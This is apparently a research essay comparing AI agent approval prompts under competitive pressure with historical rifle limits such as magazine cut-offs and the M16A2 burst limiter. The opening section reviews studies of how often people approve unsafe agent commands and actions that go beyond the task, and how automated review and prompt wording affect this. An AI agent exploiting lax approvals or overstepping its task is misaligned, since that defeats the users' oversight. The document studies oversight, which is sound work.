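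The sample is large enough to keep random error to about two percentage points either way. The bigger doubts are that the testers weren't risking their own code and that Anthropic was arguing for a new default. Anthropic also didn't report how often automated review blocked harmless commands in the same test, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and people usually take more care when they know that.

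Other evidence suggests that the pattern is real, even if the exact figure is not. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% reported that they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, 61% still reported this. The 89% does not hold everywhere either. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much higher miss rates for automated review on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

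### When people do refuse

Other experiments have produced far higher refusal rates. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the agent's task, for example by reading the user's private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, while the other 11 belonged to it. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

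In a second group, automated review let eight actions through and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. These users blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, with 10 prompts instead of 18. A user had therefore approved every excessive action that went ahead. Those approvals weren't necessarily all mistakes, since some users may have wanted the lounge pass.

A third group wrote rules in advance for whole categories of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They could have settled most decisions beforehand by choosing "allow" or "never", but they set 81% of their rules to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions the agent asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

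The wording of a prompt also affects how well it works. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and divided them among four versions of the prompt:

- With a short description of the action, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests.
- With the exact details of the action added, they approved 43%.
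- With the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps as well, they approved 33%.
- With the same facts arranged to show the combined effect of those steps, they approved 24%.

The gap between the last two versions could be chance, but the overall fall is large. However, the median decision took 33 seconds with the fourth version, compared with 16 with the first, and volunteers approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests (86% instead of 92%). A prompt that protects people better therefore slows the agent more, which gives a rival without such a prompt a larger advantage to advertise.

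The three studies differ sharply in how often something was wrong.

| Study | Who decided | Actions that deserved a no | Share refused with ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | People outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |

People seem to check more carefully when they keep finding problems. If so, approval prompts would be less effective in normal use, where nearly every request is harmless. The rarity of bad requests is the most plausible reason for the gap between the studies, but it isn't proven. The studies also differ in their participants, their tasks and the seriousness of the actions, and none of them varied only the frequency of bad requests.

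In the 2025 experiment *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks. They often avoided the manipulation by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected. This kind of oversight protects people, but it leaves the deployer's task unfinished.

### Delays that users accept

Two experiments tested the effect of delay itself, though with chat assistants rather than agents. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) made 240 people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each answer to begin. The length of the wait made no clear difference to how people used the assistant. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer did, apparently because people took the pause for deliberation.

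So a short delay may hurt a vendor less than it fears, and might even please customers. But nobody in the experiment could switch to a faster assistant. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research on web search in which users preferred the faster page even when the content was identical. Twenty seconds is also much shorter than the time an agent may wait for its user to return and answer a prompt.

Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, separated the effect of waiting from the effect of what people do while they wait. They asked 398 people to write a short essay and then find errors in passages written by AI. One group could have the assistant write text for them only after stating a position and an argument of their own. Another group could do so after an equally long delay, whatever they had written. The first group sent the assistant more prompts and finished the error-finding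 task faster, with similar accuracy. Total working time did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

Su and colleagues recruited the fixed-delay group separately, which weakens the comparison a little. Still, the result fits Reichel and colleagues' argument that two throttles with the same total delay can differ greatly in value. A vendor competing with a faster rival can better justify a delay that makes users do something useful.

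### Pressure on a limit that may not work

The race experiment concerns the pressure to drop a limit, and the tester study concerns whether the limit worked. Together they suggest that a routine approval prompt is vulnerable to competition. When a rival drops its prompt, a vendor faces pressure to follow, and if it checks its own prompt, it may find that the prompt stops about one dangerous command in seven. Dropping the prompt then reduces safety only slightly, particularly if automated review replaces it. An observer who saw only the sequence of events would conclude that competition had destroyed a safeguard, even though the prompt had never provided much protection.

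Pressure may also partly explain why the protection was missing. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of AI, some of whom said they checked its work less when in a hurry. One felt that people who don't use AI tools fall behind those who do. In the controlled experiment that followed, 36 people often missed hidden defects in an agent's code while feeling confident, but readily noticed faults that caused a visible failure. If competition makes users hurry, an approval prompt can stop limiting the agent in practice even before any vendor removes it.

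The harder case is a prompt like the fourth version in the study by Hossain and colleagues, which stopped three-quarters of unsafe requests but took twice as long. Removing it would save considerable time but let many more unsafe requests through. None of these experiments let people choose between an agent with an effective limit of this kind and a rival's agent without it.

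## Rifles with a magazine cut-off, 1860s to 1940s

Armies of the late nineteenth century fitted magazine cut-offs to their new repeating rifles and then had to decide whether to keep the cut-offs when an enemy's rifles had none. No treaty required them, so each army's limit was unilateral.

### Resistance to repeating rifles

When the American Civil War began in April 1861, most infantrymen still loaded single shots through the muzzle. Faster weapons already existed, including breech-loaders, which took a cartridge at the rear of the barrel, and two new American repeaters, the Henry and the Spencer. James Ripley, who took charge of the Union army's Ordnance Department that month, had to decide which weapons to buy.

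Opponents of breech-loaders argued that faster fire would waste ammunition and that the guns were too fragile, according to *Civil War Ordnance Bureaus* (Essential Civil War Curriculum). Ripley's own letters focus on supply and reliability. In June 1861 he complained that the army already had too many kinds of gun, which confused the manufacture and issue of ammunition, and he wanted to refuse all offers of untried weapons. In December he reported to Simon Cameron, the Secretary of War, that the Henry and the Spencer both needed special cartridges that might not be safe to transport. He added that a full magazine made the gun heavier and that nobody knew how the magazine spring would stand up to long use in the field. He also thought that the existing breech-loaders fired fast enough.

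Some of this was reasonable. *Federal Ammunition* (1998), an article for arms collectors, points out that Ripley didn't know how long the war would last, whether the army needed 75,000 weapons or a million, or whether the government's own armoury should stop to retool. President Lincoln wrote that he had tried two of the repeaters and both broke down so badly that they would have been useless in battle.

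Ripley delayed the new guns but could not keep them out. Officers and contractors used political connections to force orders through, and Spencers gradually reached the Union cavalry. In October 1864 the Assistant Secretary of War introduced Alexander Dyer, a later Chief of Ordnance, to Edward Stabler, an inventor who had patented a "magazine stop". Dyer had the manufacturer add it to the Spencers still on order. In a later letter, reproduced by Pete1052 (2011) on the Great War Forum, Dyer explained that the stop turned a repeater into a single-shot breech-loader, "reserving the charges in the magazine for use in any emergency". Pete1052 adds that Stabler was a friend of Cameron's, so connections may have helped get the stop adopted, as they had the guns.

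### Plevna and the race for a repeater

Popular histories often credit the siege of Plevna with persuading European armies to adopt magazine rifles. In 1877 an Ottoman force under Osman Pasha held the town, in what is now Bulgaria, against Russian and Romanian armies for almost half a year. *M1866 Turkish Contract Winchester*, a page on a collectors' site, attributes a decisive role to the defenders' American repeating rifles. GAT Daily, a firearms news site, repeats an account in which each Turkish soldier with a Winchester had 14 rounds loaded and a box of 500 more beside him. It adds that other armies then began to adopt magazine rifles or convert their single-shot ones.

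The Winchesters may have mattered much less. *Пибоди против Винчестера* ("Peabody versus Winchester"), a blog post by kris-reid, quotes a rebuttal that cites Osman's memoirs and other contemporary accounts as denying that the infantry at Plevna used the Winchester. Mounted units had some, but the rebuttal credits the single-shot Peabody-Martini more. The defenders also had time to dig trenches and measure distances to landmarks before the Russians attacked. None of these accounts is an academic history, and how much the repeater contributed to the defence remains unsettled.

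The siege's effect on other armies is hard to isolate because some were already interested in magazine rifles. The French navy tested the Winchester aboard a frigate in 1868, and officials recommended adopting it in February 1870, according to *Winchester Lever-Actions Go To War* in American Rifleman. British trials of magazine rifles date from 1879, two years after the siege, but this timing only suggests a link.

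Rivalry is easier to see in the 1880s. Germany converted its single-shot Mauser into a repeater in 1884. France followed in 1886 with the Lebel, the first military rifle to use nearly smokeless powder, so smoke from a soldier's own shots no longer blocked his view or gave away his position. Britain had planned to replace its single-shot Martini-Henry with another single-shot rifle. *Si Vis Pacem Para Bellum* (Harlow, 2019), a doctoral thesis on British rifle training, explains that this design was soon clearly outdated. The first British repeaters, later called Lee-Metfords, reached the troops in December 1889.

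An army that fell behind in rifles risked losing a war, but adopting the repeater meant trusting soldiers not to use up their ammunition. The magazine cut-off let an army match its rivals' equipment and still decide when its men used the extra speed. In 1887 the British government's factory at Enfield received 300 American-made Lee rifles for trials and added a cut-off to them, according to the firearms historian Ian Skennerton, whom another contributor quotes in Pete1052's forum discussion. Readers of the gun-history site Forgotten Weapons list cut-offs on French, Swiss, Italian, Norwegian and American rifles as well. This informal list suggests that many armies reached the same compromise.

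### How the cut-off worked

On a bolt-action repeater, pulling back the bolt throws out the empty case. Pushing it forward catches the top cartridge in the magazine and drives it into the barrel. The cut-off on the British Lee rifles was a flat plate that slid across the top of the magazine and held the cartridges below the path of the bolt. A soldier used it as follows:

1. He filled the magazine before the fight and closed the plate over it.
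2. He opened the bolt, took one cartridge from his pouch and put it into the breech by hand.
3. He closed the bolt, aimed and fired, then repeated the second step for the next shot.
4. When he received the order for magazine fire, he pulled the plate out. Each stroke of the bolt then loaded a cartridge from the magazine until it was empty.

The American M1903 Springfield had a lever on its left side marked ON and OFF. At OFF, the lever stopped the bolt before it could travel back far enough to pick up the next cartridge. At ON, the rifle fed from the magazine. (American Heritage, in *Firearm* (2025), reverses the two settings.)

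British orders left the soldier little discretion. An Army Order of 1 February 1890, which Harlow quotes, barred a section commander from ordering magazine fire unless a superior had told him to or he was acting independently. A soldier in a formed body could not use the magazine on his own initiative either. The 1892 regulations reserved magazine fire for distances under 300 yards, where a sudden increase in fire would have the most effect. The American army had bugle signals to tell soldiers when to open the cut-off, according to *Rifleman Q & A* (Canfield, 2021).

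British commanders worried about ammunition and control. They preferred volleys, in which a whole section fired together on command. According to the 1892 manual, volley fire "enables the expenditure of ammunition to be regulated, keeps men well in hand" and helps discipline. Colonel C. G. Slade, who later ran the army's School of Musketry at Hythe, had dismissed the ammunition worry in 1888, but he too expected soldiers to use the magazine only in the last stage of an attack.

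The cut-off also reduced the rate of fire less than it might seem. The Lee-Metford's magazine held eight rounds at first and ten from 1893, and the soldier had to refill it one cartridge at a time, so he handled each round individually whether he loaded it into the magazine or straight into the barrel. Once he had emptied the magazine, it was simpler to load single rounds, which brought him back to the speed of the old Martini-Henry. The magazine gave him one fast burst, and the cut-off mainly determined when he fired it. Without the cut-off, a nervous soldier could use up that burst at long range and have an empty magazine when the enemy charged.

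### Whether soldiers obeyed it

The cut-off did limit magazine fire in training. Harlow infers from the 1891 course that recruits kept it closed for most of their shooting. By the course's figures, only 21 of a recruit's 182 rounds came from the magazine, as did 14 of a trained soldier's 126.

A year later the trained soldier's share had tripled to 42 of 126, while a recruit's was still 21, now out of 189. The change was partly because the 1891 course also had to suit men who still carried the Martini-Henry, and the 1892 course didn't. Some of the new magazine practices were at 400 and 500 yards, although the same manual reserved magazine fire for shorter distances. The rule was therefore loosening in practice within two years of the first order.

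It is harder to judge how many soldiers kept the plate closed in combat, because Harlow draws mainly on manuals and annual training reports, which do not record this. Officers could see and hear whether their men were firing from the magazine, at least while the men stood close together and fired volleys, so the rule was easier to enforce than most rules about how people use equipment. It is safe to say that the cut-off was "kept in use" in British army training in the 1890s, and plausible that it was in battle too.

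### Mausers, chargers and the British retreat

German designers had meanwhile made magazines faster to fill by packing cartridges in groups of five that a soldier could load all at once. In the encyclopedia article *Rifles* (1914-1918-online, 2014), Dieter Storz contrasts this system with the French Lebel, whose tube-shaped magazine took eight cartridges one by one. Britain later adopted a version called a charger, a metal strip from which the soldier pushed five cartridges down into the magazine with his thumb.

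Britain went without chargers for more than a decade after Germany had clips. In the South African War of 1899 to 1902, its soldiers fought Boers armed with Mausers. Reports from the war criticised the British rifle for lacking charger loading, as Brumbaugh (2016) notes in *The Early Short, Magazine Lee-Enfield Rifle as Issued 1902-1932*. Harlow found the same complaint about slow reloading after the Tirah campaign on India's North-West Frontier. Loading loose rounds also wasted ammunition in a way the advocates of restraint hadn't expected. Soldiers, especially cavalrymen, dropped cartridges while reloading, and late in the South African War Boers followed British units to pick them up.

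In response, a committee began work in January 1900, troops received 1,000 trial rifles in June 1902, and the army approved a new short Lee-Enfield with charger loading that December. The official *Text Book of Small Arms* of 1904, which the U.K. Historic Arms Resource Centre reprints in *The Short Magazine Lee-Enfield Rifle (S.M.L.E.)*, records that the new rifle had no cut-off, though its makers left the slot in case the army wanted one again. Brumbaugh adds that the navy and the Indian Army were to have cut-offs on theirs.

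Once chargers were introduced, a soldier limited to loading single rounds fired more slowly throughout a fight than an enemy who could refill his magazine in seconds. Soldiers also had less reason to save the magazine for an emergency when they could refill it so quickly. Harlow concludes that the charger turned the magazine from a reserve into the only way soldiers were meant to load.

The army brought the cut-off back on the Mark III short rifle, introduced in 1907, but its purpose had changed. The Musketry Regulations of 1909, as amended in 1914, allowed soldiers to use it only when they were not fighting, so that they could fill the magazine without putting a round in the barrel, or empty the barrel without emptying the magazine. A contributor to the discussion with Pete1052 quotes the paragraph, which also forbids soldiers to load single rounds with the cut-off closed. Another contributor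 there still describes the lever as a way to keep the magazine's rounds in reserve. That remains the standard explanation among collectors, and it is right for the 1890s, but the army had given up that use by the time it went to war in 1914.

By then the limit no longer existed even on paper, since the rule now forbade using the lever for its original purpose. The lever was kept because it had come to serve as a safety device.

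The First World War also led the British army to drop the cut-off. On 2 January 1916 it approved a simplified rifle, the Mark III star, which lacked the cut-off, the long-range sights, the rear sight's sideways adjustment and several small fittings. HBSA's *SMLE 1914 Mk III* describes it as a wartime expedient to save production time and cost. The old rifle had more than 130 parts, nearly all of which needed milling, and the army had to replace heavy losses. By Storz's figures, Britain had started the war with about 800,000 rifles, while Germany had more than four million.

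*SMLE MkIII*, a page on an Australian firearms site, reports that the cut-off came back after the First World War and didn't disappear entirely until 1942. A reader of Forgotten Weapons describes owning a British rifle that an armourer fitted with a cut-off in the late 1940s, when the Western Allies were arming the Austrian gendarmerie. Neither source cites a document, but the first claim fits the view that the 1916 change was made for production reasons.

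### Armies that kept the lever and armies that did without

The American army kept the cut-off longest. Its Krag rifle of the 1890s had one, and according to Canfield, so did every version of the M1903 Springfield. Pete1052 writes that a design change removed it around 1941, but Canfield specifically includes the M1903A3 of the Second World War.

Canfield also thinks soldiers rarely used the lever, especially in combat, because they wanted a full magazine ready. The lever did make drill easier, because cutting off the magazine kept its internal platform from blocking the bolt when a soldier worked an empty rifle. His account is a short answer in a periodical and cites no order or survey. The American limit was therefore probably official but little used for most of its life, though the date it fell out of use is unknown. American Heritage argues that the lever left soldiers vulnerable, but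 doesn't name a fight in which it did. If soldiers had stopped using it, its main drawback was the extra parts and machining it required.

One Forgotten Weapons reader lists Germany's tube-loading repeater of 1884 among rifles with a cut-off, but the country's clip-loading Mauser of 1898 had none.

| Rifle | How the soldier filled the magazine | Cut-off | State of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| French Lebel, 1886 | One cartridge at a time | Yes | Not known |
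| British Lee-Metford, 1889 | One cartridge at a time | Yes | In use, at least in training |
| German Mauser, 1898 | Five at once | No | Never adopted |
| British short Lee-Enfield, 1903 | Five at once | Navy and India only | Dropped for the home army |
| British Mark III, 1907 | Five at once | Yes | On paper by 1914 |
| American M1903 | Five at once | Yes | Probably on paper |

### Why the limit disappeared

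Popular accounts mostly say that generals learned from experience, but they date the lesson too late. British army regulations had already banned single loading with the cut-off before the First World War began. Forgotten Weapons says that commanders feared the cost of ammunition, then realised that extra firepower was worth the price, so cut-offs vanished after the war. One of its readers writes that Britain dropped the lever in 1916 after recognising that it was useless.

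Cheaper manufacture is a much better explanation for the removal of the cut-off in 1916. The army removed it along with sights and fittings that had nothing to do with restraint, and if the cut-off did return in peacetime, few commanders can have thought it dangerous. But cheaper manufacture doesn't explain why the limit itself ended, since that happened before the part was removed.

Faster loading best explains why armies gave up the cut-off. While soldiers filled magazines by hand, holding the magazine in reserve had little disadvantage and guaranteed them a burst of fire at the critical moment. Clips increased the disadvantage and removed most of the benefit. The table fits this pattern, although the British Mark III and the American M1903 had both a clip and a cut-off. Clips made the limit pointless, but an army could still leave the lever on the rifle for decades if it did no harm.

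Combat experience affected the cut-off by pushing the British army to adopt clips. British officers could have read about German clips in 1888, but the army changed nothing then. It approved its own charger-loading rifle about three years after its men began fighting an enemy who had clips. If competition normally removes a limit as soon as a rival has something faster, the British should have switched sooner. An army in peacetime doesn't feel the effect of a rival's better rifle, whereas a software vendor loses sales almost at once when a rival has a better product.

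Better ammunition supply is a weaker explanation for the end of the limit. The new rifles' small cartridges were lighter, so a soldier could carry more of them, which the 1904 *Text Book* counts among their advantages. But the British army adopted the small cartridge and the cut-off in the same rifle, so lighter ammunition cannot explain why the limit ended more than ten years later.

The new training was probably more a result of the charger clip than a cause of the change. Once the army had these clips, it taught men to use them. It also insisted less on volleys, which had kept soldiers bunched together as a target for artillery. In 1907 Norman McMahon, the chief instructor at Hythe, argued that rapid, accurate and disciplined fire would let a thinner line of men match a dense one. In a sense, the army replaced the cut-off lever with trained judgement, though nobody seems to have measured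 whether this worked as well.

The army left the cut-off out of the home army's new rifle in 1903, without waiting for its officers to agree. In 1908 Hythe's commandant reported that "a very large number" of serving and retired officers still believed rapid fire was bound to use more ammunition.

### Whether the fear of waste was justified

The British rapid-fire tests give a rough idea of how quickly a soldier could run out of ammunition. The first two columns come from Harlow's figures for trained men. The last column shows how long 120 rounds, the number Brumbaugh says each man carried around 1911, would have lasted at that rate.

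| Years | Test | Rounds per minute | Minutes until 120 rounds ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1891–98 | 7 rounds in 60 seconds | 7 | 17 |
| 1902 | 7 in 45 | 9 | 13 |
| 1903 | 7 in 35 | 12 | 10 |
| 1904 | 5 in 25 or 30 | 10–12 | 10–12 |
| 1905 | 5 in 30 or 35 | 9–10 | 12–14 |
| 1909 | 10 or 15 in 60 | 10–15 | 8–12 |

A man firing 15 rounds a minute would have emptied his pouches in eight minutes, and a Hythe instructor, who could fire 30 or more, would have emptied his in four. Commanders therefore had reason to worry about supply. But the tests measured short bursts, and the army also intended rapid fire for short bursts, typically to keep the enemy under cover before an assault. A battalion would have run out of ammunition only if its men had fired at full speed for much longer than anyone intended. Limiting the total number of rounds used, or when men could fire fast, addressed that danger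 better than a permanently slow rifle did. The original British cut-off came close to limiting when men could fire fast.

Using more ammunition is also different from wasting it. Measuring waste would require the number of rounds per hit, or ideally per fight won, with and without the cut-off. None of the manuals or histories here includes that comparison. In one Hythe experiment that Harlow describes, 150 average riflemen defeated 100 marksmen. This suggested that volume of fire mattered more than accuracy, but officers disputed that reading, and the winning side also had 50% more men. In another trial, in South Africa in 1904, one machine gun did better than 42 good riflemen at 1,000 yards with half as many rounds. Faster fire did not waste ammunition there, but a mounted machine gun with an expert crew is poor evidence of how a frightened infantryman would shoot.

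Later figures are more alarming but weaker evidence. A reader of Forgotten Weapons says American forces used over 2,000 rounds for each casualty in Europe in the Second World War and over 15,000 in Vietnam. He names no published source, and such totals would also include fire meant only to make an enemy take cover. Still, the worry that soldiers would waste ammunition persisted long after the cut-off, and in the 1980s the American army tried to limit automatic fire to three rounds at a time.

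## The three-round burst limit on American rifles, 1980s to 2020s

The next American limits on rapid fire took an armourer to undo, unlike the magazine cut-off, which a soldier could undo with his thumb. The M14, the army's standard rifle at the start of the 1960s, could fire automatically, but most soldiers could not use that setting. According to the Navy training manual *Firing the M14 Rifle*, if a commander did not want automatic fire, the selector was removed and its shaft locked so that the rifle fired only single shots. Another Navy manual, *Shoulder Weapons*, says that most of the navy's M14s had no selector. Of the M14s then reaching the troops, 90% had none, according to an article from the time reprinted in Firearm User Network's *M14 reliability problems*. Its author, a critic of the rifle, complained that the army had developed an automatic weapon to replace a semi-automatic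 one and then issued it as a semi-automatic.

The M14's powerful cartridge made it almost uncontrollable on automatic, and the lock kept soldiers from wasting ammunition, according to Ashton Armoury Museum's *USA M14 rifle* (2021). The lock therefore existed partly because few soldiers could have hit much on automatic.

The M16 that followed was far lighter and fired a smaller cartridge. *The M-16* (Durham, 2021), a thesis at the army's staff college, gives its rate of fire as about 800 rounds a minute. In the short-range fights of the Vietnam War, this gave infantrymen more firepower than ever before, although some refused to carry the rifle because it jammed.

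Much of that fire hit nobody. By the mid-1980s, according to *Full Auto* (2011), a comment piece on Military.com, active infantry units strictly required riflemen to fire their M16A1s, the version then in service, only as semi-automatics. The army was already limiting automatic fire by order when a mechanical limit arrived.

### How the burst limiter worked

A burst limiter is a trigger mechanism that stops automatic fire after a set number of rounds. The M16A2, the next version of the rifle, replaced the automatic setting with a burst setting that fired at most three rounds per trigger pull. Soldiers could still fire single shots.

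A three-position cam counted the shots, and it did not reset when the soldier let go early. If he fired two rounds and released the trigger, his next pull fired only one, and he had to pull again to get three. Changing magazines or clearing a jam mid-burst had the same effect. A soldier entering a room could not be sure whether his first pull would fire one, two or three rounds.

The cam also turned when a soldier fired single shots, and the trigger's weight and feel differed at each of the cam's three positions. The trigger pull therefore changed slightly from one shot to the next, even when the soldier was aiming carefully. The limiter was meant to restrain automatic fire, but it also made single shots less consistent.

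### A Marine Corps rifle

The Marine Corps wanted the new rifle and started its own improvement programme with the manufacturer Colt in January 1980. A joint programme with the other services followed. In late 1981, 20 Marines and 10 soldiers spent about three weeks comparing 30 prototypes with 30 M16A1s. The Marines wanted sights and ammunition for targets out to 800 metres, tougher parts and a three-round burst limit in place of automatic fire. They adopted the M16A2 in 1983.

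The main objections came from Osborne and Smith (1986), in *Analysis of M16A2 Rifle Characteristics and Recommended Improvements*, a research note for the Army Research Institute. Osborne worked for a contractor and Smith for the institute's unit at Fort Benning, the home of the infantry school. They called removing automatic fire a mistake that solved no problem and created many. They also argued that the Marines, who were short of rifles, had taken what Colt already had available.

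The note is dated February 1986, but Osborne and Smith did the work between October 1982 and May 1983. By the end of 1982 they had sent five interim papers to army decision-makers and Marine project officers. The army therefore had their objections years before it ordered the M16A2 in 1986. The Loadout Room's *When The Army Resisted the M16A2, Part 3 of 3* recounts that the army accepted the Marine rifle as it was and filed the note without acting on it. The note carries a disclaimer that it does not represent official policy.

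### What the tests measured

The Marines claimed that the limiter improved accuracy and saved ammunition. Osborne and Smith wrote on the eighth page of their note that "no data were generated during the test to support these contentions", and they knew of no such data from elsewhere. Critics of the limiter often cite this statement.

Osborne and Smith worked mainly from the Marine Corps's test documents and did not run a full trial of the limiter themselves. They showed that nobody had measured a saving, but there may still have been one.

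The 1981 test did measure reliability, and the new rifle did badly.

| Test | Rounds fired by each type | Failures to fire, M16A1 | Failures to fire, M16A2 prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 26,010 | 0 | 52 |
| Cold weather | 30,000 | 4 | 159 |

Bad ammunition caused 27 of the 52 failures in the main test. The other 25 were mechanical, about one for every 1,000 rounds fired. Osborne and Smith suspected the limiter, which added nine parts to the rifle. But the prototypes also had a different barrel and fired different ammunition, so we can't tell from the totals how many failures the limiter caused.

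The test was a poor way to judge burst fire. The troops cleared rooms with blanks and did no close-range or timed live firing. The testers tried only one burst length, three rounds, and the Marines had no equipment for recording where the rounds of a burst landed. Osborne and Smith thought single shots would probably have hit more targets in every exercise that used bursts.

Osborne and Smith offered two arguments in place of data. The first was that a longer burst can't be less likely to hit than a three-round burst, because the third round leaves the barrel before the fourth fires, and so the first three rounds land in exactly the same places. That is correct for a single burst, but a soldier who has to stop after three rounds may aim again before firing the next three. Osborne and Smith had some evidence against this objection. When they fired longer bursts from a rifle on a bipod, the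 third round often landed farthest from the target and later rounds came back towards it. A soldier firing without a support might not see the same pattern.

The second argument for the limiter was that it would save ammunition. A soldier holding down the trigger on automatic empties a 30-round magazine in just under 2.5 seconds. With the limiter, emptying it takes ten quick pulls and about five seconds. Soldiers in Afghanistan later carried seven magazines, or 210 rounds, which at these rates would last about 17 seconds on automatic and 35 in bursts, not counting the time to change magazines. Even with the limiter, a determined soldier could still run out. It would help most with a frightened one who held down the trigger without thinking, but nobody tested how often that happened.

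Osborne and Smith also pointed out that if shorter bursts were always better, two rounds would beat three and single shots would beat both. Nothing in the test justified the number three. The three-round burst did have a technical basis in the G11, an experimental German rifle that fired so fast and with so little recoil that three rounds spread across an area the size of a man. The G11 also had a fully automatic setting.

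They doubted that waste was the right thing to worry about. Units in Vietnam, they wrote, rarely got into trouble by running out of ammunition. They also wrote that almost all soldiers there returned fire, whereas many in the Second World War and Korea had failed to shoot at all, though they cited no study for this comparison. They feared that officers who relied on the limiter would supervise their men's fire less closely, and that a unit might then use more ammunition.

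Their case was better reasoned than the Marines', but they had little more data than the Marines had and were promoting their own rifle design. They proposed asking combat veterans which trigger they would want in close combat, and running a test that nobody could win with single shots alone.

### Exempting special operations forces

The M4 carbine, a shorter version of the M16A2, came into service around the early 1990s with the same limiter. Many of its early users objected to the limiter and wanted automatic fire, according to American Rifleman's *250 Years of the U.S. Army*. *Beefier carbines en route to Soldiers* (Vergun, 2014) reports that special operations forces have used the fully automatic M4A1 since 1994. The rest of the army kept the limiter for another 16 years.

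When the army changed course, it adopted the exempt units' weapon. PEO Soldier, the army office that buys soldiers' equipment, called the change an upgrade to "the Special Forces' M4A1". It first amended its existing M4 contract so that the manufacturer delivered 9,582 M4A1s instead. Because of the exemption, special operations forces had already used the design in the field for years.

### Removal

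Fort Benning asked for the conversion in 2010. That September, army headquarters made the M4A1 the standard carbine, according to the U.S. Army's 2012 handbook *Small Arms-Individual Weapons*. The army also held a competition for a new carbine, which *Army Begins Equipping Soldiers with M4A1s* reports ended in June 2013 without a winner. Large-scale conversion began at Fort Riley in Kansas in 2014, at about 300 carbines a day. Technicians fitted a heavier barrel and an automatic trigger, then used a laser engraver to change "Burst" to "Auto".

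The U.S. Army had about 483,000 carbines to convert and had finished over 94,000 (19%) by April 2016, according to *PM Individual Weapons* (Muldowney, 2016). A later Army briefing puts the number converted at over 176,000 (36%). By June 2018 the army had converted 259,000 (54%), according to *U.S. Army Mandates New Procedures for M-4A1 Carbines* (Miller, 2018). It was then checking every M4A1 because one had fired when a soldier moved the selector to automatic without pulling the trigger.

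The army originally planned to finish the conversions by the end of 2019, but *US Army Continues M4 Modernization Program* (Moss, 2020) shows that the fiscal 2021 budget still included money for them. PEO Soldier's *M4/M4A1 Carbine* gives fiscal 2022 as the target for having only M4A1s, including new ones bought to replace the army's M16s. The army may have missed that target too.

### Suppressive fire, a better trigger and the enemy

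Army officials gave two main reasons for the change. One was suppressive fire, which keeps an enemy under cover while other soldiers move. Sergeant Major Doug Maddi of PEO Soldier told reporters in May 2014 that soldiers needed automatic fire for this and that those in Afghanistan had asked for it. The other was a consistent trigger. When the programme launched, officials told Stars and Stripes (*Army service rifles getting significant upgrades*) that automatic fire mattered less for its speed than for giving soldiers the same trigger pull every time.

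The two reasons support different changes. The need for a consistent trigger justifies removing the limiter, but a trigger that fired only single shots would also have met that need. Only the need for suppressive fire, or some other use for speed, justifies restoring automatic fire. The M4A1's trigger met both needs and was already in production, so the army never had to choose between them.

Neither reason was new, because by 1983 Osborne and Smith had described how the limiter made the trigger inconsistent and had listed suppressive fire among the uses of an automatic rifle. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Army riflemen no trigger finger too quick*, summarising a Military.com report, nevertheless says the Marines and the army realised only later that the limiter caused the trigger problem. By 2010 the army had fought for nearly a decade in Afghanistan and Iraq, and its soldiers were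 asking for the change themselves.

Enemy weapons explain even less about the timing. Osborne and Smith had warned that every potential enemy had automatic rifles, and that the army had bought the M16 partly because soldiers felt outgunned by the AK-47. The Marines and the army still adopted the limiter and kept it for more than two decades, though their likely enemies had automatic rifles throughout. A rival's freedom from a limit is therefore not always enough to prevent or end it.

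Combat may still have added to the pressure. At the Battle of Wanat in Afghanistan in 2008, soldiers' M4s quickly overheated, according to American Rifleman. Those carbines had the burst limiter, so the overheating is a better argument for the M4A1's heavier barrel than for its trigger. The fiscal 2021 budget mentions "erosion of close combat capability relative to peer competitors", but the same passage covers sights, magazines and cleaning kits. Staff Sergeant Lincoln Dockery, arguing for the limit, told Stars and Stripes that with automatic fire, Americans would stop aiming and just hope to hit something, as he said the enemy did.

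The army removed the limiter with as little published evidence as the Marines had for adopting it. In 2013 it tested converted carbines to check that the new parts did not make them less reliable. Vergun mentions no test of hits or ammunition use, and notes that automatic fire is less accurate and less efficient than bursts. Colonel Douglas Tamilio, the programme manager, left leaders in the field to teach soldiers when to use the new setting. *Full Auto* warned that this would take extra training time and ammunition. Without evidence that soldiers got either, the change looks more like removing the limit than replacing it with training.

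### Why it lasted about thirty years

The simplest explanation is that soldiers rarely wanted more than single shots. *Full Auto* claims that soldiers never used the burst setting, and that most veterans, including special operators, considered single shots highly effective for suppressing an enemy. Training also favored single shots. Osborne and Smith noted that soldiers could raise their score on any army shooting course by switching from automatic to single shots. An experimental course at Fort Benning in 1982 taught infantrymen to fire one aimed shot every second or two, and used short bursts mainly to show how much less accurate bursts were.

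"Never" is probably an exaggeration, since the claim comes from a comment piece that wasn't based on a survey, and some soldiers did ask for automatic fire. But if it is roughly right, soldiers would have fired much the same way without the limit, so few had reason to oppose it. The limit still affected the trigger on every shot, much as an approval prompt delays an agent even after its user has stopped reading the prompts.

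The exemption for special operations forces may have helped the limit last by satisfying the soldiers who had the most use for automatic fire and the most influence over equipment. That would fit the 16 years between the exemption in 1994 and the general repeal, but it can't explain why the limit lasted the eight years before the exemption. None of the army's documents mention such an effect either. There is much stronger evidence that the exemption made the repeal easier, because the army could order the M4A1 under a contract it already had.

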